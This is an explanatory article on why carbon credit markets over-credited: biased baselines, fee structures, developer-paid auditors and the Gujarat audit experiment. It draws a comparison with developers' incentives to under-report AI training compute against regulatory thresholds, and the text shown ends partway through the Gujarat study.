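# Markets where no party wants accurate numbers: carbon credits and AI compute reports

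## What is a carbon credit, and what is a compute report?

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. It is also called an offset, because most buyers count it against a tonne of their own emissions. A compute report is a statement in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tells a public authority how much computation was used to train the model. In both cases, a party with a stake in the figure calculates it, and other people have to rely on it. Compute reports are only a few years old, but carbon credits have been on sale for more than two decades, long enough for researchers to find that many of them did not represent a tonne that had been kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it.

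The trade in credits grew out of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first international climate agreement to set binding targets for industrial nations. Its Clean Development Mechanism allowed companies in rich countries to invest in emission-cutting projects in poorer ones. The reasoning was that a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so it makes sense to cut emissions where cutting them costs least.

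Credits are now traded in two kinds of market. In compliance markets, governments and firms buy them to meet a legal obligation, for example under an emissions trading scheme. In voluntary markets, companies and individuals buy them to meet their own goals, such as a promise to be "carbon neutral". Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, count 3.3 billion credits from the Kyoto mechanisms and 1.9 billion from the main independent programmes. Verra, a non-profit organisation in Washington, DC, runs the largest independent programme. Its projects supplied 64% of the credits that users retired (used up) in 2024, according to Ostfeld (2025), in *Offsetting Accountability*, a paper for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. The two markets overlap, and Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025)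 provides for the use of its credits in both.

### From project to certificate

Suppose a company, known as the project developer, wants to sell credits for keeping a tropical forest standing. The registry, in this case Verra, sets the rules, approves the project and issues the credits. Other registries work in a broadly similar way.

The developer first chooses a methodology, an approved procedure for calculating a number of tonnes from facts about a forest. If no existing methodology fits, developers may propose their own, as Verra's *Develop a VCS Project* explains (VCS stands for Verified Carbon Standard, Verra's main set of rules). The developer then studies the pattern of deforestation in the surrounding region and calculates the baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The developer puts all of this in a project description.

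Validation comes next. According to the chart in Verra's *VCS Project Lifecycle*, the developer's side selects an auditor from firms that Verra has approved. Verra opens the project to public comment for 30 days. The auditor checks the project description, including the baseline, against the rules. In a reply to critics of its auditing system, Verra described the auditor's job as determining whether a project has credibly followed the rules. An auditor can therefore approve a baseline that follows the methodology but is far from the truth. Verra reviews the auditor's work, raises any queries, and registers the project, but no credits exist yet.

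The project now runs for a defined monitoring period. The developer records how much forest was lost, compares the loss with the baseline and claims a reduction in a monitoring report. An auditor verifies the report. Ostfeld points out that the auditor can be the same firm that validated the project at the start. Verra carries out a second review. Once Verra approves, the developer can request issuance, for which it pays a levy. Verra then deposits the credits in the developer's account, each with its own serial number.

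The developer can then sell the credits, directly or through intermediaries. The final user, perhaps a manufacturer with a climate target, retires them, which permanently removes them from circulation so that nobody can use the same tonne twice. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* uses a separate term, "cancellation", for permanent removal for other purposes, such as compensating for credits that Verra should not have issued.

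By this point a developer, at least one auditor, a registry and a buyer have all handled the number, and each had a financial reason to welcome a larger one.

### The subtraction

The definition of a credit in ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles* (2024), the standard of a body that assesses quality in the voluntary market, already contains a piece of arithmetic: emissions in the baseline scenario minus emissions under the project, with an adjustment for leakage. Leakage means emissions that the project merely pushes elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next valley. Probst and colleagues write the same thing as a formula:

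reduction = baseline − (project emissions + leakage)

In Verra's example of the simplest case, a forest releases 10 tonnes with the project and would have released 50 without it, so the project earns 40 credits, one for each tonne avoided. The table below uses a larger, invented example that includes leakage to show how the method can go wrong. The middle column gives the developer's figures, and the right-hand column gives the figures for the same project if the forest was in less danger than the developer assumed.

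| Tonnes of carbon dioxide | As the developer calculates | With the true baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Project emissions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Leakage | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reduction | 35,000 | 5,000 |

The registry issues 35,000 credits, 30,000 more than the tonnes the project really avoided or removed. This is called over-crediting. Every measurement on the ground in this example is correct, and only the baseline is wrong. The method subtracts other quantities from the baseline, which makes the error proportionally larger, so a baseline two and a half times too high produces seven times too many credits.

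In the extreme case, the owner would have left the trees standing anyway, so the true baseline equals the project's emissions and the real reduction is zero. Specialists call such a project non-additional. Research reviewed by Probst and colleagues suggests that American forestry projects under California's rules came close to this. Owners who enrolled had already harvested less than average for decades, and the rules often compared their land with a regional average, so they could earn credits without changing how they managed the forest.

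Nobody can measure the baseline, even years later, because it describes what would have happened to the forest if the project had never begun. Project emissions are measurable, at least in principle, since a forester or a satellite can establish how many trees remain. Verra stresses that it issues credits only after a project has delivered its reductions, not on the basis of a forecast. This guards against projects that fail, because it replaces a predicted figure for project emissions with a measured one, but the baseline is still an estimate.

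As a substitute, researchers usually pick forests that resemble the project area but have no project, and treat what happens there as the baseline. This is better than trusting the seller, but the result is still an estimate and depends heavily on which forests the researchers pick. Two teams evaluated an overlapping set of 26 forest projects this way. When Probst and colleagues compared the results, one team's figures implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other's implied 18.5%. The project-by-project estimates agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.4).

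Occasionally we can see almost directly what would have happened without carbon credits. Two chemical plants in the Clean Development Mechanism earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that arises as waste in making a refrigerant. During periods when the rules barred them from claiming credits, the plants generated less of the gas, so their output while credits were available evidently overstated what they would have produced otherwise. Forest projects don't allow this kind of comparison.

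Buyers are no better able than researchers to judge a carbon credit's quality, and usually less able. *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) classes carbon credits as credence goods, the economists' term for goods whose quality is hard to judge before purchase and not readily apparent afterwards. Someone who buys bad steel may find out when the beam bends, but a company that retires a worthless credit holds the same certificate as a company that retires a good one.

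### How large the error has been

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects. Each study compared its projects with a control group, with their own past or with values from the scientific literature. They estimate that fewer than 16% of the credits issued to these projects represented real reductions, and that about 812 million of the 972 million credits probably did not. (Those two numbers imply about 16.5%, a negligible difference.) The share of credits that represented real reductions was 68% for destroying the industrial gas HFC-23, 25% for avoided deforestation, 16% for destroying SF₆, another industrial gas, and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The studies found no statistically significant reduction for wind power in China or forest management in the United States, and Probst and colleagues count both as zero.

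That last choice is somewhat harsh, since failing to detect an effect does not prove that there was none. Other choices were lenient, because the calculation ignores the risk that a protected forest later burns and the possibility that two projects claim the same tonne. The sample covers 19% of all credits issued by the main programmes, and it is not random. For instance, it includes no credited landfill-gas or coal-mine projects, because nobody had produced a qualifying study of them. The 16% is therefore the share of good credits among the projects studied, not in the whole market, although the researchers suspect that many of the remaining credits have similar faults.

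Verra disputes the evidence on forests. In January 2023 the *Guardian* reported, relying mainly on two studies led by Thales West, that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. West also co-authored the later synthesis. Verra called both studies "patently unreliable". It mainly objected that West's team had matched forests on physical features such as slope and distance from towns, but left out forest type, farming practices and economic pressures. The comparison forests might therefore have faced little threat, which would make the projects look useless. After *Science* published the second study that August, Verra's *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023) added that the study covered only 24 of 93 registered forest projects.

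The complaint about matching is serious, because a substitute baseline is only as good as the resemblance between the project and the areas it is compared with. But the evidence Verra prefers also shows over-crediting. Verra judged a third study, by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, to be mostly reliable, and cited its finding that forest projects had reduced deforestation by 47% in their first five years. A project can slow deforestation and still receive too many credits. When Probst and colleagues compared that study's results with the credits issued, they found that an average of 42% of the credits represented real emission reductions. The dispute over forests does not affect the findings on wind farms, cookstoves or industrial gases. The exact percentage for forests remains uncertain, but there is little doubt that the projects received too many credits.

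### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of parameters, a very long list of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. This process is called training, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations. Each FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

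Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing total training compute with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's performance would then be the car's speed. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its full rated speed, and developers use many thousands of chips at once.

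A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes extra duties or presumes that they apply, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, and more capable models can do more damage if they fail or someone misuses them. Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely, though they concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

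A compute report tells the authority how much compute a developer used, or expects to use, to train a particular model. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has reason to under-report its training compute, whereas a seller of carbon credits gains by claiming more tonnes.

For a model that already exists, someone with access to the right records could in principle count the operations the chips performed, without estimating a baseline. Two honest developers could still report different figures for the same work, because no agreed standard settles what belongs in the total. Most estimates, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cover only the final large training run, while the EU's approach also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. An authority can settle this dispute by defining what to count, whereas a forest's baseline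 cannot be observed under any definition.

Compute reports may be no more accurate than carbon credits, even though somebody could check them, because the people with access to the records may have no reason to look or may prefer not to know the answer. Over-crediting persisted partly because all the parties to a sale could accept the error. An assessment of either number should therefore begin by establishing who, if anyone, loses when it is wrong.

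## Why did everyone in the carbon credit market gain from a larger number?

In most trades, buyer and seller have opposing interests in how the quantity is measured. If a coal merchant bills for ten tonnes and delivers nine, the customer is a tonne short and will complain. Carbon credits lack this check. In September 2023 Barbara Haya, who led a study of forest credits at the University of California, Berkeley, said that buyers, sellers, registries and auditors "all benefit from more credits", as Common Dreams reported. Her claim calls for some caution, because Carbon Market Watch, an environmental group critical of offsetting, paid for research by her team. But the legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes the same point in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, and adds that it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Fee schedules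 and purchasing records largely support them, although the parties gained in different ways and some gained far more than others.

### Developers and their choice of method

A developer who receives more credits for the same forest has more to sell, at almost no extra cost. Delacote and colleagues describe a further problem, adverse selection. Selling credits is most attractive to owners whose projects would have gone ahead anyway, or whose baselines are too high, because they can claim reductions with little effort. Even if every applicant were honest, a registry would attract many weak projects unless its rules screened them out.

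Developers also had considerable freedom over the number. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) measured this freedom in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*. They took four forest projects, each using a different Verra methodology, and applied all four methodologies to each project to calculate seven alternative baselines. The table gives the hectares of forest that each baseline predicted would be lost without the project, over periods ending between 2017 and 2020.

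| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Developer's official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

Across the four projects, the highest baseline was on average more than 14 times the lowest, and the ratio was about 24 in Brazil and 25 in Peru. Ostfeld slightly misstates this result as "up to 14 times more credits" for the same project, since 14 is an average and applies to baselines. The ratio for credits could be larger, because the subtraction used to calculate them magnifies differences between baselines.

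Much of the spread in Brazil came from the choice of mapping algorithm. Two of the methodologies require a map of where in a region loggers and farmers are most likely to clear land next, and the developer can choose the algorithm that draws it. Under one of these methodologies, the Brazilian project's baseline for its first five years was 320 hectares with one algorithm and 8,713 with another. Many developers use the software package that includes both algorithms.

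Verra required developers to test several maps against past deforestation and use the most accurate. Early versions of the two methodologies required a match of 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape, but later versions replaced those figures with a much weaker threshold. In an earlier review of nine projects whose baselines had all passed validation, West found that the best map scored 11.7% and that three scored below 1%.

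These reconstructions show how much room developers had, but not that any of them abused it. The official baselines in Brazil and Peru fall well within the reconstructed range. In Colombia and Congo the official figure is higher than every alternative, though West and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to differences in the underlying data. The Congo project took its deforestation rate from a comparison region about 650 kilometres away, which was apparently more populated and closer to major markets. But Haya's team, which examined the same four methodologies, concluded in a passage quoted by Ostfeld that developers often made choices that produced high quantities of credits when Verra's rules called for conservative choices.

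Some developers had also helped write the rules that their projects followed. Wildlife Works, which wrote the Congo project's official description, had co-written the methodology that the project used. *Embracing imperfection*, a paper on the risk of over-crediting, notes that developers often write methodologies and also take part in the public comment on them. Verra says that its staff and independent experts review every draft extensively. But according to Ostfeld, Verra approved a cookstove methodology that the developer C-Quest Capital had helped write for its own projects, while C-Quest's chief executive sat on Verra's board.

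A project developer who writes a generous method earns more each time it is used. Other developers who adopt it also earn more, so generous methods have an advantage over strict ones whenever a project can use either.

### The registry's levy

Verra's income depended on the number of credits much more than on the number of projects. Under an earlier version of Verra's *Program Fee Schedule*, a developer paid a flat $2,500 to have a registration request reviewed and then $0.20 for every credit issued. A project with a million credits therefore brought Verra $200,000 at issuance, and halving the claim would have cost Verra $100,000. Ostfeld calculates that issuance fees came to $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of Verra's revenue.

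The registry, Verra, took in more money as the market boomed. Its tax returns, as compiled by Civic Intelligence, show income from its programmes rising from $11.8 million in 2019 to $39.0 million in 2021. Carbon Pulse reported that its net assets nearly quadrupled over the same period. Verra is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders to take the surplus, but it still needs money to pay its staff and to grow.

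Other registries also charge by the credit. ACR (2026), an American registry, charges nothing for issuance but collects an "activation fee" on each credit. Since December 2024, Verra has also charged $0.02 for each credit an account holder transfers, retires or cancels. Verra also sold places in a fast-track review queue, a pilot running through September 2026, at a price that depended on how many credits the developer expected to receive, according to ESG Post's *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews*.

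A strict registry also risks losing the developer. Delacote and colleagues describe a trade-off between stringency and participation, in which a programme with strict rules may attract hardly any projects. Ostfeld argues that developers shop around among registries as well as methods, and that registries therefore have little reason to withdraw a generous method.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on methods. All four methodologies that West and colleagues tested belonged to Verra, so the 14-fold difference is not evidence for or against rivalry between registries. If anything, it suggests that a forest developer did not need to leave Verra to find a favourable method.

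### Auditors and middlemen

Auditors had reason to prefer a larger number even without a commission on each credit, because the developer chose and paid them and would need another monitoring period verified in a year or two. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast that auditors who refused a significant share of a client's credits would be unlikely to get more work, and that nobody has to tell them this.

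Auditors are also a modest source of income for registries. Gold Standard (2025), another large registry, charges a firm $8,000 to apply for approval as an auditor and $2,500 a year after that. A registry that removed auditors would lose these fees and have fewer firms to process new projects.

Brokers and resellers often operate between the developer and the final user, and their business grows with the number of credits in circulation. Their earnings are hard to establish. Ostfeld cites an investigation in which 90% of intermediaries did not disclose their fees or profits. Some companies were on both sides of the trade. Shell, the largest known buyer of credits in 2023, also acted as the authorized representative of at least nine rice-growing projects in China, brokered their credits and used nearly two million of them to offset its own gas shipments.

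### What the buyers were paying for

Buyers benefit from an inflated number even though they are paying for tonnes that do not exist. They use the certificate, which works equally well whether or not the tonne behind it is real. In a compliance market it legally counts at face value, and in the voluntary market a company can count it at face value when announcing how much it has offset. Over-crediting increases the supply of certificates, which makes that announcement cheaper.

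Offsetting could be very cheap. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) covers 89 multinational oil, car and airline companies, which together retired about a quarter of all voluntary credits in 2022. The airline easyJet offset 78% of its emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers, and spent the equivalent of 2.7% of its capital expenditure. Delta Air Lines offset 44% and spent the equivalent of 1.8%. These two spent the most in the sample relative to their size, while Shell's figure was at most 0.25%. An airline could hardly have cut its emissions by three quarters for that amount by changing its own aircraft.

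Many companies passed even this cost on to their customers. Airlines offered credits to passengers at the checkout, and oil companies sold fuel as already "offset". A company has little reason to investigate credits when its customers pay for them and decide whether to buy them, and a passenger who adds a few euros to a ticket has no way to check them.

The largest buyers, at least, could afford better credits. Gregory Trencher and three colleagues examined the credits that the twenty biggest corporate users retired between 2020 and 2023. According to Ostfeld, they estimated that 87% were unlikely to represent real or additional reductions. In Kyoto University's *Demand for low-quality credits undermines the voluntary carbon market* (2024), Trencher concluded that offsetting as practised could not replace government policies that make large emitters change their technology and supply chains.

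The 87% is close to the estimate by Probst and colleagues that roughly 84% of the credits in their sample were not real, although the match is only approximate because the two teams measured different things. If the twenty companies had been screening for quality, their holdings should look clearly better than credits in general, and they do not. A later synthesis, 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets integrity challenges and emergent responses*, also finds that most corporate buyers relied on cheap, low-quality credits.

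The companies' reasons for buying credits are less certain. Ostfeld argues that fossil fuel companies use credits as a shield so they can put off cutting their own emissions. Stolz and Probst found little sign of this overall. Companies that bought credits had cut their direct emissions about as much as other companies, and their targets were about as ambitious. Most companies spent too little on credits to displace other spending, although the airlines with the largest programmes were an exception. The researchers mention public image as a likely motive and don't rule out altruism. Whatever the motive, the people who approve capital spending seldom look closely at an item that makes up less than 1% of it.

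### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a forest project avoids 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the registry issues 300,000 credits, which sell for $5 each. The registry charges the developer $0.20 per credit. One buyer wants to claim 300,000 tonnes. If the registry had issued only 100,000 credits, the buyer would have had to buy the other 200,000 from a more careful developer, registered elsewhere, whose credits are accurate and cost $15 each.

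| Party | If the registry issues 100,000 | If the registry issues 300,000 | Gain from the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (sales minus levy) | $480,000 | $1,440,000 | $960,000 |
| Registry (levy) | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Auditor | Its usual fee | Its usual fee | A client more likely to return |
| Buyer (cost of claiming 300,000 tonnes) | $3,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,000,000 saved |

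The buyer gains most, even though it seems to be the party that was cheated. This result depends on the assumed price of $15 for an accurate credit. If accurate credits also cost $5, the buyer would neither save nor lose anything. If the buyer refused to pay $15, it would have claimed fewer tonnes in the accurate case, so it would gain a larger claim instead of a saving.

The losses fall on people outside the transaction. The atmosphere contains 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the buyer has declared offset, and the damage is spread over everyone, in amounts too small for any one person to notice. The careful developer has lost a $3 million sale, probably without knowing that it was possible. If the buyer's customers paid extra for a "carbon neutral" product, they have lost out too, and they are even less able than the buyer to find out.

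### A different problem from Akerlof's

Delacote and colleagues apply economists' standard account of markets in which buyers cannot judge quality to carbon credits. The account comes from George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will offer around $7,000, the average. Owners who won't sell a good car for less than $8,000 withdraw, buyers realise that mostly lemons are left, and the price drops towards $4,000. Good cars disappear from the market even though some people would happily have paid for them.

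The carbon market has some of the same problems. Good projects often cost more to run, and their developers may give up if they can't charge more. Delacote and colleagues also report that traders take an offer to resell a credit as a hint that something is wrong with it.

But Akerlof's buyer is worse off if he gets a bad car, so he will pay a mechanic to inspect it first, and the owner of a good car will offer a warranty to win him over. The carbon credit buyer in the worked example would be $2 million worse off if somebody told the truth about the project before the sale, so he has no reason to pay for an inspection as long as the certificate is accepted.

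Prices offer a partial test of whether buyers wanted real tonnes and only lacked information. Independent agencies have rated credits since 2020, so such buyers should have paid more for better-rated credits. According to Delacote and colleagues, buyers often did not, and the worst-rated credits can still cost more than the best.

The test is imperfect because many ratings are not public, and buyers can't pay extra for a rating they haven't seen. Not all buyers were indifferent to quality, and *Embracing imperfection* points out that some check individual projects themselves. The link between rating and price has strengthened in the past two years, and credits from methods approved by the standards body ICVCM now sell at a significant premium. Some buyers probably couldn't judge a credit's quality, while others didn't need it to be high.

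Better information can fix a market for lemons because buyers will act on it for their own sake. Where buyers need only the certificate, information helps only if someone else, such as a regulator, a journalist or a customer, imposes consequences for holding a bad one.

### Who did lose, and when

The claim that everyone gained seems to overlook reputation. A registry's business depends on trust, and a company caught with worthless credits may face ridicule or a lawsuit. Verra, a registry, presents itself as having a stake in quality. In reply to Haya's team, it called scrutiny of the market "essential and necessary" and described its mission as keeping the planet habitable.

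Reputation was a weak restraint, even if the registry was sincere. The registry collected its levy on the day it issued the credits, while any embarrassment came years later or never. When it did come, the buyer could say in good faith that a recognised registry had issued the credit and an approved auditor had checked it. The buyer usually kept the certificate. Verra says credits issued under its older methods "remain fully valid".

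Careful developers had a more direct grievance, because they lost customers to cheap credits from projects with inflated figures. They came closest to having an opposing interest. But a developer who objected to a rival's baseline had to argue about how much forest would have been cut down without the project, and had to persuade a registry that earned more if the rival's baseline stood. Publicity was risky too, because a buyer who read that forest credits were unreliable might stop buying any of them. Developers also had this grievance only about other projects' numbers, since none lost money from receiving too many credits for its own.

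The market's collapse is the strongest evidence against the thesis. Its value fell from about $2 billion in 2021 to around $500 million in 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast. Most of the fall came in 2023, when sales dropped from $1.9 billion to $723 million. Ostfeld attributes this to press reports of worthless credits and to buyers waiting for new guidance. Sellers, brokers and registries that had profited from inflated numbers now had far less business, so over-crediting evidently did hurt them.

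However, it hurt them late, and it hurt all of them together. Verra's carbon standard dates from 2005, and developers who had sold their credits by 2021 kept the proceeds. The slump also left the market not much smaller than before the boom. *Challenges and lessons learned for REDD+ finance and its governance* puts the market's value in 2020 at $473 million, the highest since 2012. Most importantly, the losses bore little relation to who had caused them, since the price of forest credits fell by 23% on average in 2023 for accurate and inflated projects alike. A developer choosing a baseline in 2021 could not have prevented the slump through restraint alone, and could expect the whole $960,000 from a generous baseline but only a tiny share of any later damage to confidence in the market.

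Verra, by contrast, was large enough to suffer much of the damage itself. Its issuance fees for 2023 imply total revenue of about $29 million, down from $40.5 million in 2021. It also made a net loss of $9.3 million in 2023, its largest ever. Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Verra makes $9.3m net loss in 2023 as investments grow* (2024) links the loss to spending on digital systems and on a new forest methodology. Verra released that methodology in November 2023 to replace the four that West and colleagues had tested, though credits from the old methods stayed on sale. Independent contractors now draw the risk maps, so developers can no longer pick the algorithm.

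## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

The auditor is the only party handling a carbon credit whose role is to question the number, but the project developer chooses and pays the auditor. Verra points out that this arrangement, called client-pays auditing, is also used for financial audits, food safety inspections and environmental certificates. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Because the arrangement is nearly universal, there is little to compare it with, and the best evidence on whether it distorts results comes from factories in India rather than from carbon projects.

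### Two reasons to side with the client

One reason an auditor may side with a client is the fear, already described, of losing the next job. Giles told the climate news outlet Drilled that an auditor who rejected 80% of a project's credits would never find work with another developer. Her figure reflects an estimate by Probst and colleagues that roughly this share of the credits in their sample were not real. An auditor can probably trim a claim by 5% and keep the client, so the commercial pressure should be strongest on large errors, which matter most.

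The other reason is self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of one's own side without noticing. Giles described two laboratory experiments on it in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast. In one, researchers asked auditors to imagine that they represented the seller in an invented transaction. The auditors supported the seller's view more than people without that role did, even though nothing depended on their answers. In the other, researchers made financial auditors explain their reasoning to a small panel, hoping this would make them more careful, but the bias got worse.

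Giles gave no figures for either effect, and a hypothetical case in a laboratory differs greatly from a professional audit. But the first experiment removed the commercial motive, so fear of losing a client cannot explain its result. Making auditors justify themselves apparently does not reduce the bias, but changing who hires them might, because they favoured whoever they thought they were working for.

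This kind of bias needs room for interpretation, and auditing a carbon project leaves plenty. Giles told Mongabay, in *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), that she had counted more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit. Many of them concern things that nobody can observe, such as whether the project would have gone ahead without carbon credits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) gives the example of large wind and hydropower projects in China. Auditors accepted that these projects depended on credits, although many already had state-backed finance and the government's renewable energy mandates supported them.

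### 95 over-credited projects

In 2025 Coglianese and Giles published a study, *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility*, along with an editorial in *Science*. To find out whether bad audits came from a few careless firms, they looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves. Verra or peer-reviewed research had already identified all 95 as seriously over-credited.

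Auditors had checked these projects 305 times, about three times each. Of the 33 auditors still active on Verra's list in December 2024, 21 had carried out at least one of these audits, according to the pair's replies to critics, which REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*. Four auditors approved the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, which Giles said had received up to 30 times the credits it deserved. All four were still auditing when she spoke about it.

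If nearly two thirds of the auditors on the list had approved at least one of these projects, it is hard to blame a few incompetent or dishonest firms, and removing the worst two or three would not have kept bad projects out.

Coglianese and Giles's study cannot show how often audits fail. They picked its 95 projects because the projects were bad, and Verra issues credits only after an audit, so an auditor was certain to have approved every one. A large firm that audits hundreds of projects is also likely to have approved at least one of the 95, even if it seldom makes mistakes. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many claims each auditor had rejected or reduced. Transparency International U.S. wants failed verifications to be disclosed, which would help.

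The study also cannot show that payment caused the failures, because all the auditors worked under the same client-pays rules, with no independently paid auditors for comparison. Coglianese and Giles acknowledge both limits. They wrote that the sample was not meant to be representative, and they claim only that the result is "consistent" with a structural problem.

Verra replied, after its own initial review of the same projects, that just four auditors were responsible for most of the validations where problems had been found. Both counts can be right, because Verra counted only validations, while Coglianese and Giles counted any firm that had carried out any audit. If Verra's figure is correct, suspending four firms would have done more good than you would expect from the count of 21. Neither side says how many other projects each firm had audited, so we can't tell whether the four were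 unusually lax or had simply audited more projects.

### Whose job is it to make sure a credit is real?

The auditors' trade body, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, also rejected the study. It warned that mischaracterising auditors' work could undermine trust in them, according to Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025). The association accused Coglianese and Giles of "misrepresentation through selective sampling", which is unfair given how plainly they described their sample.

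The association's more important argument was that auditors assess whether a project conforms to its methodology and the registry's rules, while issuing the credits is "the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry. Verra took much the same view and added that the research behind the list of 95 projects had not identified auditing as the fundamental problem. Verra thought it unfair to blame auditors in the cookstove cases, where the developer C-Quest Capital had disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive, who now faces criminal charges. For the forest cases, it pointed to old methodologies that it has since replaced. It conceded that auditors had performed badly only in the rice cases, where it suspended four firms involved in 37 projects.

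This is a substantial defence. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told Drilled that if the methodology is weak, verification is "effectively window dressing" even when the auditor does a good job. Benedict Probst similarly told Mongabay that methodologies would often still be flawed even if the audits were fixed.

A case from India shows how little a conformity check may involve. Drilled's reporter found a project that claimed to have handed out 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs. Its documents listed only about 20 interviews with recipients and gave each recipient's location only as a state, such as Uttar Pradesh, which has well over 200 million inhabitants. On Cullenward's account, the methodology may not have required anything more precise. If so, the auditor followed the rules but could not have known whether the bulbs existed.

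Coglianese and Giles answer that the people selling credits describe auditors differently. Verra's website calls validation and verification "critical to ensuring the integrity and quality" of its projects, and Coglianese and Giles quote a stronger claim by Verra, that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real. A buyer who reads this will assume that somebody independent has checked that the tonnes exist. But the association says that job belongs to the registry, which is not independent because it earns a levy on every credit it issues.

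Even an auditor who only checks conformity has to decide whether an assumption is reasonable or a source reliable, and can favour the client each time. According to Coglianese and Giles, the association acknowledged what it called "subjective bias" in auditors' work and called the practical difficulties of dealing with it "unresolved". The boundaries of the job are also unsettled. Giles says in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast that Verra has recently criticised auditors for missing things that fall outside the methodology.

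Verra replied by asking "who else would" pay the auditor if the developer didn't. It argued that each project is different, so those most closely involved have to negotiate the fee, and that what matters is having systems to keep auditors independent. Verra requires auditors to be accredited under an international standard, and its staff review every audit before it issues credits. Since 2024 it has also scored auditors on consistency and accuracy, and it can suspend those who do badly.

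The United Nations body setting up a new carbon market under the Paris Agreement gave a similar answer when Drilled asked about conflicts of interest. Its standards require auditors to analyse threats to their own impartiality, such as selling consultancy to a project or helping to finance it, but do not address the fact that the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

Oversight has evidently not solved the problem yet. In July 2026, two years after Verra introduced its scorecards, ICVCM (2026) reported that challenges with the performance and oversight of auditors "persist across the system". ICVCM added that no single registry can fix them, because accreditation bodies and international standards are also involved.

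### The Gujarat experiment

None of this shows whether auditors would report different numbers under a different arrangement. Duflo and colleagues tested that directly in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The scheme had safeguards that would be respectable for any carbon registry. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

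Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. A factory could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but visiting a typical textile plant and analysing the samples properly would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the samples they reported.

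Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued under the old one.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
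| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a flat fee of 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expect | A 20% chance for each reading |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In year two, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

For a back-check, staff from independent engineering colleges visited the same plant unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, the researchers used these results to set auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

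Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the existing system, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual chimney emissions.

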